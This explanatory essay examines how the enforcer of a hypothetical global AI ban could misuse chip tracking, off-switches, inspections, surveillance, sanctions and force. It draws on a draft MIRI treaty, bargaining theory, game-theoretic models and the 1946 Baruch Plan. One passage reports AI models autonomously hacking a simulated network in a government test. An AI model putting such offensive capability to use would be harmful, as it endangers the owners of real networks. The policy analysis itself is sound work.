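# Constraining the enforcer of an AI ban against abusing its dominance

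## What could the enforcer of a worldwide AI ban do, and what would count as abuse?

A worldwide AI ban would prohibit developing general artificial intelligence beyond a set level in any country. Narrower systems, such as a program that reads medical scans, would stay legal. No such ban exists. Its supporters worry that companies may build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. They think this could cause human extinction.

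A ban would need an enforcer, meaning a state, a group of states or an international body that detects and stops violations. The enforcer would have to locate the world's most powerful computers, inspect them, track the people who program them and, as a last resort, destroy equipment. It could use much of the same power against targets other than hidden AI labs, such as a trade rival or a newspaper.

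### What a ban would forbid, and why everywhere

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that argues for a halt. The draft bases its limits on the size of a training run, the long computation in which large numbers of chips adjust the billions of numbers inside an AI model until it does its tasks well. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The draft prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allows smaller runs without permission.

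That limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. Nobody could legally train a new model as large as many already in use, although those could keep running. Scher and colleagues admit that they chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how large a training run must be to become dangerous. They would also restrict research into better training methods, since these let someone build the same model with less computing.

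The argument for covering every country is that a pause by the leaders would last only until someone else caught up. If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next competitor would take perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but the argument holds even if they are far off.

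Enforcement is also harder because trained models are easy to copy. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster of chips to run. The finished model is a file that fits on an ordinary hard drive (the top openly released ones are about a terabyte), and a state that claims to have deleted it could hardly prove that no copy survives. A ban therefore has to stop the training, wherever it happens. The advocates' case for a powerful enforcer depends on the premise that superintelligence is fairly near and hard to control, and readers who reject either part will find the case weak.

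### Why chips are the control point

Unlike software, AI chips are not easy to copy or hide. They are processors specialised for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that training requires. MIRI notes that the American company NVIDIA designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them with machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Most of the world's AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres. In Barnett's view, this makes it fairly easy to track new chips from the factory, but chips already sold are harder to find, especially where smugglers have left no records.

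The MIRI draft would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to move into a monitored facility. A well-funded university laboratory owns a cluster of roughly that size. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a week to reach 10²², where monitoring starts.

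The computing limit would have to fall over time, though, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The estimates Barnett collects put the yearly saving between threefold and sixtyfold. Something that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would then take 10²² in a little over four years at the slow end, or in just over one year at the fast end. Unless research restrictions slow this down, an enforcer that starts by watching giant data centres will have to watch university laboratories, and possibly home computers after that. Its powers would therefore probably have to grow for the ban to keep blocking the same abilities.

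### The tools, and their other uses

**Chip tracking and off-switches.** The enforcer would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence and data on electricity use to locate the chips. The resulting register would also reveal every rival's computing capacity, which would be useful to a military planner or a competing company. An off-switch is a mechanism in the chip that stops it working unless it receives valid authorisation. Under a ban that leaves existing AI running, most chips with an off-switch would be doing lawful work, perhaps for hospitals, banks or armies. Whoever controls the authorisation could halt that work during a trade dispute.

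**Inspection.** Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Developers of medium-sized models would also have to show their code and data. The draft allows challenge inspections too, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request. Inspectors could use this access to spy. An inspector checking that a company is not training a forbidden model may learn how its permitted products work, and a visit to a military data centre could expose far more than AI. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

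**Surveillance of researchers and data centres.** Enforcing a ban on research means monitoring people. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. He adds that relatively few people can advance the most capable AI, which should limit the intrusion and make it hard for a state to recruit top scientists for a secret project unnoticed. But he also considers asking internet providers to look for the traffic patterns of a training run spread over many small sites. This search would take in the traffic of people who have nothing to do with AI, and a government could use the same access to learn who is in touch with a journalist or an opposition party.

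**Cyber sabotage.** The enforcer breaks into a forbidden project's computers and disables or corrupts them. The same skills work against a rival's power grid or a ministry's email, and AI is making such attacks easier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, an imitation company network and the hardest of its hacking exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

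The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the research division's Windows machines. AISI had planted no way in, and the models had to do original security research and build some of their own tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, longer than the headline's five, and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

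*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the attacker. The models ran with their safeguards off. The network was small and had no real users. It had automatic protection software, but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. One important Windows defence was off, the software updates dated from before September 2026, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines already inside the network. A state hiding a forbidden data centre would presumably have a security team, and might cut the site off from the internet. However, AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

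Both Astra models are general-purpose systems, but an enforcer that follows its own ban can develop only narrow AI tools, which are built for one kind of task, such as finding hidden data centres or breaking into networks. The Zero Energy result is no evidence that a narrow tool could do as well. Under rules like MIRI's, the enforcer could keep using existing general models, but so could other states that have them. An enforcer that wanted a clear lead in hacking would be tempted to train a stronger general model, which it forbids everyone else to do.

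**Sanctions.** The enforcer could cut a violator off from trade, freeze its assets or refuse visas to its citizens. States already use such measures for many purposes, and chip controls can serve several at once. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. In an interview that covered these limits, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited both safety and competition, saying American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Under a ban, other states would have trouble telling whether a new restriction was meant to improve safety or to hold back a competitor.

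**Force.** The MIRI draft permits narrow cyber and military operations, which it calls Protective Actions, as a last resort against a facility that is developing superintelligence. A large data centre may serve an army or a stock exchange as well as an AI project, so the enforcer could cripple a rival by striking one under the pretext of enforcement. A believable threat to strike could be enough to win concessions unrelated to AI.

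### Who the enforcer might be

How easily anyone could misuse these tools depends a good deal on who holds them. A single state could act fast, without anyone else's agreement. The danger is greatest if that state has dominance, a lead in enforcement tools so large that no other state can resist or punish their use without unacceptable harm to itself.

The MIRI draft centres on a US–China pair. Each government has the means and the motive to watch the other, which should make it harder for either to use the enforcement tools against its partner. This gives less protection to smaller countries and to the two countries' own citizens. Pairing the governments also doesn't by itself stop them from quietly tolerating each other's hidden projects.

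In a wider coalition, more states would have a say, and a few would have leverage. The Netherlands and Taiwan, for example, host companies that almost every maker of advanced AI chips depends on. But a wider coalition would also make decisions more slowly, so Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the number of parties with power over the agreement small.

An international body would employ its own inspectors and answer to its member states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear sites. It would likely have no army and few spies, so it would have to borrow soldiers and spies from its strongest members. A dominant state could therefore end up enforcing the ban in the body's name. The four types can overlap. For example, the MIRI draft puts a technical body under the US–China pair and invites other states to join.

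### Three abuses

The enforcer abuses its position when it uses its powers for something other than stopping forbidden AI, or secretly exempts itself from the ban. An enforcer that destroys a lawful data centre because of bad intelligence does serious harm without abusing its position in this sense, though the victim may never believe it was a mistake.

*Use against rivals* means that the enforcer uses its tools against another state that is complying with the ban, to gain a military, economic or political advantage. For example, during a tariff dispute, the enforcer could withhold authorisation from the chips that run the other country's ports until that country gives way.

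*Use against citizens* means turning the enforcer's powers on people at home who are doing no forbidden work. For example, an agency might be given the right to read AI researchers' messages to catch illegal projects, then search those messages to find out who gave a newspaper an embarrassing document. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but say the present course carries more.

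A *secret exemption* is a hidden programme in which the enforcer does what the ban forbids to everyone else. For example, a government could move 10,000 H100s into a classified military data centre before the ban starts and leave them off the register. At the round-number speed used earlier, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the legal maximum, in under two weeks. Barnett warns that states may stockpile chips before a ban and may refuse to let anyone count those in sensitive military sites. Exceptions that the enforcer declares openly are different, such as the special training runs for safety or medical purposes that the MIRI draft allows its technical body to approve.

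If the enforcer secretly exempted itself from the ban, there would be no victim to complain. A country notices when its ports stop, but outsiders would learn of a hidden training run only if someone found the chips or a participant talked. The exemption could also make the other abuses easier by giving the enforcer better tools than anyone else has.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China are talking about AI but have announced no limit on training it. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs. The American name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence"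 for AI in general, not in its older sense. The Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI Dialogue".

Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he hoped the two sides would set up a channel to notify each other of risks and would exchange standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Afterwards he announced a narrower agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

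MIRI imagines a ban arriving in stages, with channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs coming early. Negotiated limits on training come later, only after the United States and China have both begun tracking their own chips. So far, the two governments have agreed on a channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariffs.

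## Why is a dominant state's promise of restraint hard to believe?

Suppose the future enforcer of an AI ban promises to use its tools only against forbidden AI. Even if its government is sincere, other states would hesitate, because they have to guess how a later government will behave once they have given up their own advanced AI and can no longer retaliate. This is a commitment problem, in which others don't believe a promise because the promiser will later gain by breaking it and nobody will be able to stop it.

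### Fearon's account

The best-known account of the problem comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asks why states fight when both sides lose lives and money in a war, and both would do better to agree at the start to whatever settlement they reach at the end. Part of his answer is that governments hide their strength and bluff about their resolve. But he also thinks they sometimes can't trust each other to keep a deal, even when each knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

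His simplest example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can count on that peace. Repeated dealings often help people build trust, but they don't help here because the first betrayal is fatal.

A similar problem arises when one state is growing stronger. In an illustrative version of Fearon's model, two countries dispute the revenue from a canal, worth 1 unit a year. Each values any year's revenue at nine tenths of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 units. If they fight today, each has a 50% chance of winning the canal for good, and the war costs each of them 1 unit. From next year, the rising country's chance of winning will be 90%.

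If the declining country fights now, it can expect 4 (5 minus the cost of 1). A permanent even split would be worth 5, so both countries would prefer it to war. But by next year, fighting will be worth nothing to the declining country (a 10% chance of 10, minus the cost of 1), and the rising country will be able to take all the revenue without a fight. The only concession the rising country can credibly offer is this year's revenue, worth 1. The declining country therefore attacks, and both end up worse off than under the even split.

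Neither government in this example is greedy or misinformed. Fearon writes that the declining state fears a later invasion less than "the peace it will have to accept after the rival has grown stronger". States considering an AI ban might have the same fear. Even if the enforcer never bombed anyone, it might ask for slightly better trade terms each year from countries that can't refuse.

The disputed object can itself be a source of power. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union went to war with them. A country asked to let a foreign government hold the authorisation codes for its AI chips would likewise worry less about the codes' current value than about what their holder could demand later.

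German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, and Russia had no believable way to promise restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger, but Fearon doubts that this fear alone produced the war. He had described several kinds of commitment problem, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced them all to large, rapid shifts in power. If that is right, an enforcer that gains its tools slowly should frighten others less than one that gains them all at once, but AI may not allow a slow shift. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk that states will attack before a rival finishes building it. A ban is meant to remove that danger, but an enforcer whose own lead was growing quickly could bring it back.

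One solution Fearon offers is for a rising state to give away some of the sources of its new strength, which it may want to do if this saves it from attack. European powers once practised "compensation", under which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. The enforcer of an AI ban could similarly give up something it would need to abuse its position, such as sole control of the off-switches.

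### Can a strong state tie its own hands?

John Ikenberry, another political scientist, is more hopeful about promises. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) studies what the leading states did with their new power after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A winner can dominate weaker countries, withdraw and leave them to their quarrels, or build institutions that limit its own freedom in return for their consent. Ikenberry argues that the last option is often worthwhile, because the winner gives up some quick gains but gets an order that the others accept and that may outlast its lead.

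Ikenberry argues that joint institutions bind a strong state by making its commitments hard to retract and by limiting what any member can do with a temporary advantage. He compares this to a constitution, under which a party that loses an election accepts the result because it expects to survive and compete again. A weak state might accept a strong neighbour's lead for the same reason. He expects binding to be most attractive when the gap in power is large, since weak states then have the most to fear and strong states have the most to trade. He also thinks democracies can bind themselves more firmly than other states, partly because outsiders can see how they make decisions and can lobby them.

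His main evidence is the order the United States built after 1945, including the NATO alliance. When the Soviet Union collapsed, America's lead over its nearest rival was larger than any leading state had held for three centuries. Many scholars expected Europe and Japan to build up power against it. They did very little of this in the following decade, and NATO survived the loss of its enemy.

A state enforcing an AI ban would have some reason to behave as Ikenberry suggests. It would find hidden data centres more easily if other governments shared intelligence, opened their customs records and let inspectors in. It would also want cooperation from the Dutch and Taiwanese companies that advanced chips depend on. If it became known for stealing trade secrets or bullying its partners, it would lose some of this help and become worse at enforcing the ban.

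But Ikenberry himself says that the United States tried to lock other states in while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and interest, go further. Glaser argues in *A Flawed Framework* (2019) that a powerful state can't effectively limit its own use of force when the stakes are high enough. He adds that the theory of binding is about relations among members of the order. The Soviet Union never joined NATO, and China is now a target of America's alliances in Asia, so binding explains little about how the United States treats either country. This is a serious problem for an AI ban, which would have to reassure China above all.

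Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubted that institutions limit a leading state's power at all. He argued that they "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states" (quoted by Henry Nau in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, his 2002 exchange with Jervis and Schweller). An institution with enough force to restrain weak members got that force from the strong state and remains its instrument, while one that is independent of the strong state has no force to restrain it with. Schweller's explanation for why America's allies didn't turn against it after the Cold War is that they thought its intentions were benign.

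In the same exchange, Robert Jervis agreed that an institution won't stop a major power that has decided to break the rules. But he thought Schweller was looking at too late a stage, because institutions can influence which tools a government has when it makes that decision. Jervis gives the example of chemical weapons, which the British, German and American armed forces disliked and neglected between the world wars. Their leaders therefore found these weapons less attractive in the Second World War than they would have after years of investment. Institutions can also create habits and build up groups inside a government that have an interest in keeping the rules.

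Schweller replied that this influence is hard to disprove, since its defenders can always say that a state would have broken more rules without the institution. He proposed a test. If Jervis is right, states should break the rules less often over time, even when the leading state is in decline. The record since then is not encouraging. In *Reflections on After Victory*, Ikenberry (2019) compared his theory with later events, including the Iraq War and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-1945 order. In the latter case, the leading state turned against institutions it had built.

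Jervis's point about tools seems the most useful part of this debate for an AI ban. A rule against misusing a tool depends on the enforcer's continued goodwill, but the enforcer can't misuse a tool it never built. Any limits would have to come early, while the enforcer still needs other states' consent.

### Who guards the guardians?

If a promise isn't enough, somebody has to watch the enforcer, and then somebody has to watch the watcher. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, addresses this problem. Hurwicz helped found mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that self-interested people following them produce a good result, and he pointed out that even well-designed rules don't enforce themselves. Economists often call an arrangement stable if no participant can gain by changing strategy alone, but they usually count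 only the legal strategies. In what Hurwicz calls the "true game", people can also cheat, and enforcement succeeds only if cheating is less attractive than obeying. An AI treaty might therefore look stable only because the analysis leaves out the enforcer's option of running a hidden data centre.

If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. Hurwicz suggested several ways to end it. Some rules need no guard because a device enforces them, such as spikes at a car park exit that slash the tyres of anyone driving the wrong way. Some officials are honest and have enough power to discipline others. Ambition can also lead officials to act against corruption. He describes senior judicial officials who advanced their careers by setting up a sting against an agency that took bribes. Voters can act as guardians at the top, because they can vote out supervisors who tolerate corruption below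 them.

He also imagined joining the chain of guards into a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2, so every guard is watched without the need for a fourth. An AI ban could use the same arrangement. For example, the United States could inspect China, China could inspect a group of other countries, and that group could inspect the United States.

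Hurwicz's circle of guards works only if being watched makes a guard behave, which requires a watcher who can see what matters and act on it. When one state is dominant, watching fails to restrain at least one guard. For example, the group inspecting the United States might find a forbidden training run and publish the evidence, but have no member that dares to impose sanctions. The circle works best among guards of roughly equal strength, or guards who each control something the strongest one needs.

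Voters are a better check on some abuses than others. They have a direct interest in stopping an agency from reading their messages, though they can act on that interest only if they learn about the spying and can still vote freely. They have less reason to stop a government from using its chip controls to get cheap imports, and they can't punish a programme they don't know about.

### When would an agreement hold?

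*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) offers a simple model of how strong a state must be before it gains by breaking an AI agreement. The paper is about guarantee processors, which are secure components beside AI chips that check computations against agreed rules and can block them. The wider proposal includes rules about who must sign a change to those checks, but the model would apply to most agreements to limit AI.

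The players are two major powers that have agreed to limits. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it, for example by starting a forbidden training run. Once one discovers that the other has cheated, it drops the limits too, and an unrestricted race begins. Four numbers settle the result:

- *U(C)* is the value of the agreement to each side while both keep it. Aarne and Petrie set this at 1.
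- *U(W)* is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. A figure of 2 would mean that a government values winning twice as much as the present balance.
- *P(doom)* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both, through loss of control over AI, a great war or some terrible misuse.
- *P(W|D)* is the chance that the state that cheats first wins the race.

A state that loses the race gets 0, and so does everyone if there is a catastrophe. A cheat therefore gains only if the race ends safely and it wins. The agreement holds as long as the expected value of cheating is lower than the value of keeping it:

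U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In their main example, Aarne and Petrie take U(W), the value of winning, as at most 1.5 and P(doom) as at least 10%. Cheating is then worth at most 1.35 (1.5 × 0.9) times the chance of winning, while keeping the agreement is worth 1. If inspectors catch the cheat quickly, the race starts nearly level and the chance of winning, P(W|D), is close to 0.5. Cheating is then worth at most about 0.68, so the agreement is safe. Cheating becomes tempting only when the chance of winning reaches about 0.74, or odds of roughly three to one.

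Both starting figures are guesses, as Aarne and Petrie more or less admit. The 10% comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise the survey figure because it covered futures with international cooperation as well as futures without it. The 1.5 is a compromise, since a government that only wanted as much territory and wealth as possible would value winning at 2 to 10, while one content with its present position would value it at near 1. The table applies their condition to several values.

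| Value of winning, U(W) | Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | The agreement holds if the first cheat's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |

In the last row, a government that values victory ten times as highly as the present balance would cheat even if it would probably lose. The model therefore gives some reassurance about cautious governments but almost none about very ambitious ones.

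### What dominance does to the model

Aarne and Petrie have two fairly equal powers in mind, but a dominant enforcer knows where its rivals' chips are, may be able to switch them off, and can sabotage any attempt to catch up. Its chance of winning after breaking the ban might be close to 100%.

With P(W|D) at 1 and the other figures unchanged, breaking the agreement is worth 1.35 and keeping it is worth 1, so the agreement fails. Faster detection, the main benefit of inspection in this model, no longer helps, because the other side learns of the violation but can't win the race that follows. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, says that a workable pact has to make cheating both detectable and damaging to the cheater. A dominant state's cheating can still be detected, but it no longer damages that state.

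Only fear of catastrophe can hold the enforcer back. If it is certain to win, the condition for restraint becomes P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). (Aarne and Petrie give the bound as 1/U(W), but this doesn't follow from their inequality.) At a U(W) of 1.5, the government would have to believe that racing carried more than a one in three risk of catastrophe, and at 2, more than one in two. Some supporters of a ban do think the danger is that high, and a government that had fought hard for a ban might agree with them. But it would have to keep believing this through changes of leadership and years in which nothing went wrong.

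That protection is weaker than it looks. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state almost certain to win could make its project safer by giving up some of its lead to work slowly and test more. They leave this out because it matters little for the balanced agreements that interest them, but it matters a great deal for a dominant enforcer. The enforcer's scientists could tell the president that the one-in-three figure applies to a frantic race between equals, and that a careful national project with no competitor would carry a 5% risk. At that risk, breaking the ban would be worth 1.43.

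Other states could try to secure the enforcer's restraint by offering concessions. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country lagging in AI might do this to make the agreement worth more to the leader. With the original figures, the concessions would have to raise the agreement's value to the leader from 1 to more than 1.35. The weaker states would then be making concessions to the enforcer so that it doesn't use its power, which is close to the outcome they feared.

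### Abuses that start no race

The model covers a secret exemption, but not an enforcer that uses its existing tools against a rival. For example, a government doesn't need a new training run to threaten to switch off another country's chips in order to win a tariff dispute. The threat doesn't make a runaway AI more likely, so the fear of catastrophe that supports the agreement gives the government no reason to hold back.

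Without the catastrophe term in the model, any gain is enough to justify coercion that is certain to work and has no downside for the government using it. A government would bully a neighbour even to improve its position from 1 to 1.05. The threat of retaliation ordinarily deters this, but a dominant enforcer needn't fear it. A government could therefore keep the ban faithfully because it is sincerely terrified of superintelligence, and still abuse its powers over everyone else.

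The risk could return if victims of coercion left the ban and started building advanced AI themselves, which would endanger the enforcer too. The enforcer might hold back to avoid this, but the threat to leave would do little to restrain it if it could find and destroy any project they started. The threat is more serious coming from several large states at once, or from one that has hidden some chips.

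Aarne and Petrie, like Fearon, also leave out citizens. They treat each state as a single actor with one set of interests, so they don't count it as a loss to anyone when a government spies on its own critics. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a superintelligence strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the people controlling it great power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to survive. They treat this, along with loss of control and the risk that rivals will attack the project, as a reason not to race. The argument might persuade a legislature or the public, but it is less likely to persuade the few people who would hold the power.

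### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–49

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and for part of that time it proposed to give them up. This is probably the closest historical parallel to a state offering to enforce a ban on something it already has.

The first version of the offer was the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the State Department released in March 1946. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led its expert advisers. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, supplied many of the ideas. The advisers thought inspection alone would fail, because if countries could lawfully run their own reactors and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each one was secretly making material for bombs. They proposed instead that an international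 authority control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants itself. Any national plant of that kind would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

The authority would also spread its plants among different countries. A government could still seize the ones on its territory, but its rivals could seize the plants on theirs, and everyone would have some warning. The advisers tried to make sure that a seizure would bring no decisive lead, rather than ask governments to trust a promise never to seize a plant.

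President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. When Baruch did so on 14 June 1946, he added demands that violators be punished swiftly and that no country be able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union relied on its veto in the Security Council, where it could expect to be outvoted. Baruch also spelled out that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. This was partly a change of emphasis, since the Acheson–Lilienthal report had already allowed American production to continue for a time, but the order of steps was now central to the dispute.

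Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. A treaty would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require states to destroy their existing bombs within three months. Detailed arrangements for control could follow. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Each side asked the other to go first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to outsiders and stop work on a bomb before the Americans disarmed. Gromyko's required the Americans to destroy their bombs, their only advantage, before the Soviet Union accepted serious inspection. Whichever side went first would have had little left to bargain with if the other stalled.

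Removing the veto didn't solve this problem either. The United States would formally have been as open to punishment as any other country, but it's hard to see who would have punished the only country with atomic bombs. The Soviet Union, however, could easily imagine a majority made up of American allies voting to punish it. Schweller's objection to binding institutions fits this case well.

On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect because the Security Council still had to act, and the Soviet Union could block the plan there, as it did in 1948. Talks had broken down by the summer of 1949, and in August the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

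Historians disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. Some put much of the blame on Washington. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon* (1980), argued that American officials expected their monopoly to last far longer than it did and so saw little need for concessions. Acheson later wrote that Baruch's words on punishment were almost certain to destroy any chance of Soviet agreement. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), drew on Soviet sources to argue that Stalin wanted his own bomb and that a friendlier American approach would probably not have changed this. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, months before the United States offered any plan. Barton Bernstein, writing in 1974, divided the blame more evenly and concluded that neither government would take the risks the other required.

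Bernstein's reading is the closest to Fearon's theory, but the surviving evidence doesn't clearly show why Stalin wanted the bomb. He may have been determined to build one under any terms, in which case we can learn little from the failure about whether better safeguards could have made an American promise believable. Or he may have wanted one so badly because he saw no safe way to live beside a country that had one.

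The United States' conduct while it alone had the atomic bomb is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the theory. A few prominent people called for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, but Truman's government never launched one, and its attempts to use the bomb for coercion were vague and mostly unsuccessful. So a state can show restraint even when it can't prove in advance that it will. But the United States wasn't dominant in the sense that matters for an AI ban. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and roughly fifty in mid-1948, while the Soviet army was strong enough to threaten most of western Europe. Some of the restraint may have been moral, and some surely came from fear of a long war. An AI enforcer that could disable its rivals' computers without risking an invasion would have less to fear.

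## What checks do existing proposals place on the enforcer?

Under MIRI's draft agreement, probably the most detailed published set of rules for an AI ban, the United States and China would have to agree on almost every collective decision, including decisions about themselves. Each could therefore veto its own punishment. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether a great power should have such a veto. The main restraint on each country is that the other can watch it and, if necessary, sabotage its forbidden projects.

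Scher and colleagues offer the text as an example for negotiators to rework and leave many details to later annexes, so some of its gaps may be simple omissions.

### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. MIRI says its only members would be the United States and China, "initially and perhaps ultimately". The Council would set policy, approve challenge inspections and appoint a Director-General to run a technical body that tracks chips and monitors training. It could act only by consensus, so either member could block any decision, and each could also veto the technical body's decisions. The two could invite other governments to join a debate, but those governments would have no vote.

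Requiring consensus between the United States and China protects each from the other, so China would not have to fear a hostile majority the way the Soviet Union did in 1946. The other members have no comparable protection. They cannot block what the two agree on or make the Council act when the two disagree.

The two Council members could also rewrite the agreement, since an amendment takes effect for every member government as soon as both accept it. Together, they could delete the limits on their own use of force. Other governments can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the draft gives that conference no vote on changes. Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule makes the agreement hard to weaken, but the rule only prevents one Council member from weakening it without the other.

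Only the Director-General can act quickly. If waiting would be dangerous, he or she can immediately change the computing limits, the size at which a chip cluster must be monitored, or the definition of forbidden research. The change lapses after 30 days unless both Council members approve it. This is a useful limit, but the draft has no rule against reissuing the same change on day 31, or against using the power to loosen the limits. Thirty days of looser limits would be long enough for a large training run. A Council member can probably veto a change sooner under its general veto over the technical body, though the text doesn't make this clear.

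### Use against rivals

Some of the draft's routine powers would be useful in a trade dispute. Any training run large enough to need monitoring requires written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, who must both be at the site. Either inspector can refuse or demand changes, with no deadline and no duty to give reasons. An American inspector could hold up a French drug company's model for months to help a competitor in Boston. France's only remedy would be the general disputes procedure, in which the United States has a veto.

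The two governments would also learn a great deal about the other members. Every 90 days, each member must send the technical body a register of its chip clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers. The technical body must pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This lets the two governments check each other, since neither can get the technical body to hide evidence from the other. The remaining members have no such access. Inspectors and technical staff must protect commercial and military secrets, but these duties don't bind the two governments that receive the data.

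Misuse of force would do the most harm, and the draft has more rules about force than about any other tool. Under Article XII, any member can take a Protective Action without the Council's permission if it has "credible evidence" that a state or group is developing superintelligence or is about to. That evidence is easier to supply because the draft counts any unauthorised training above the limits, even slightly above, as an attempt to build superintelligence.

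Unless the matter is urgent, the acting state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state can't use it as a pretext for taking territory or resources, overthrowing a government or pursuing wider military aims. The state must publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but it can delay the statement until "security permits" and leave out the evidence. In return, other members promise not to retaliate against a "measured" action or treat it as aggression. The Council reviews each action afterwards.

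Suppose the United States destroyed a lawful data centre in a smaller member state, citing fabricated evidence. The victim could raise a dispute, and the United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The victim could then ask the Council to rule. But a ruling needs consensus, and no clause bars a Council member from taking part in a case about itself, so the United States could block any ruling against its strike.

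The promise not to retaliate covers only actions that meet the draft's conditions, so the victim of a strike could argue that it was free to respond. The United States would answer that the strike was lawful and that any response would break the agreement, and nobody would have the authority to settle the dispute.

The victim might also struggle to end the action. The attacker must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, but an attacker that sits on the Council might be able to veto the certificate. Otherwise, the action can end if the attacker decides that the threat has passed, or if the victim surrenders or destroys its chips. Losing the chips would suit a government that attacked to cripple a competitor.

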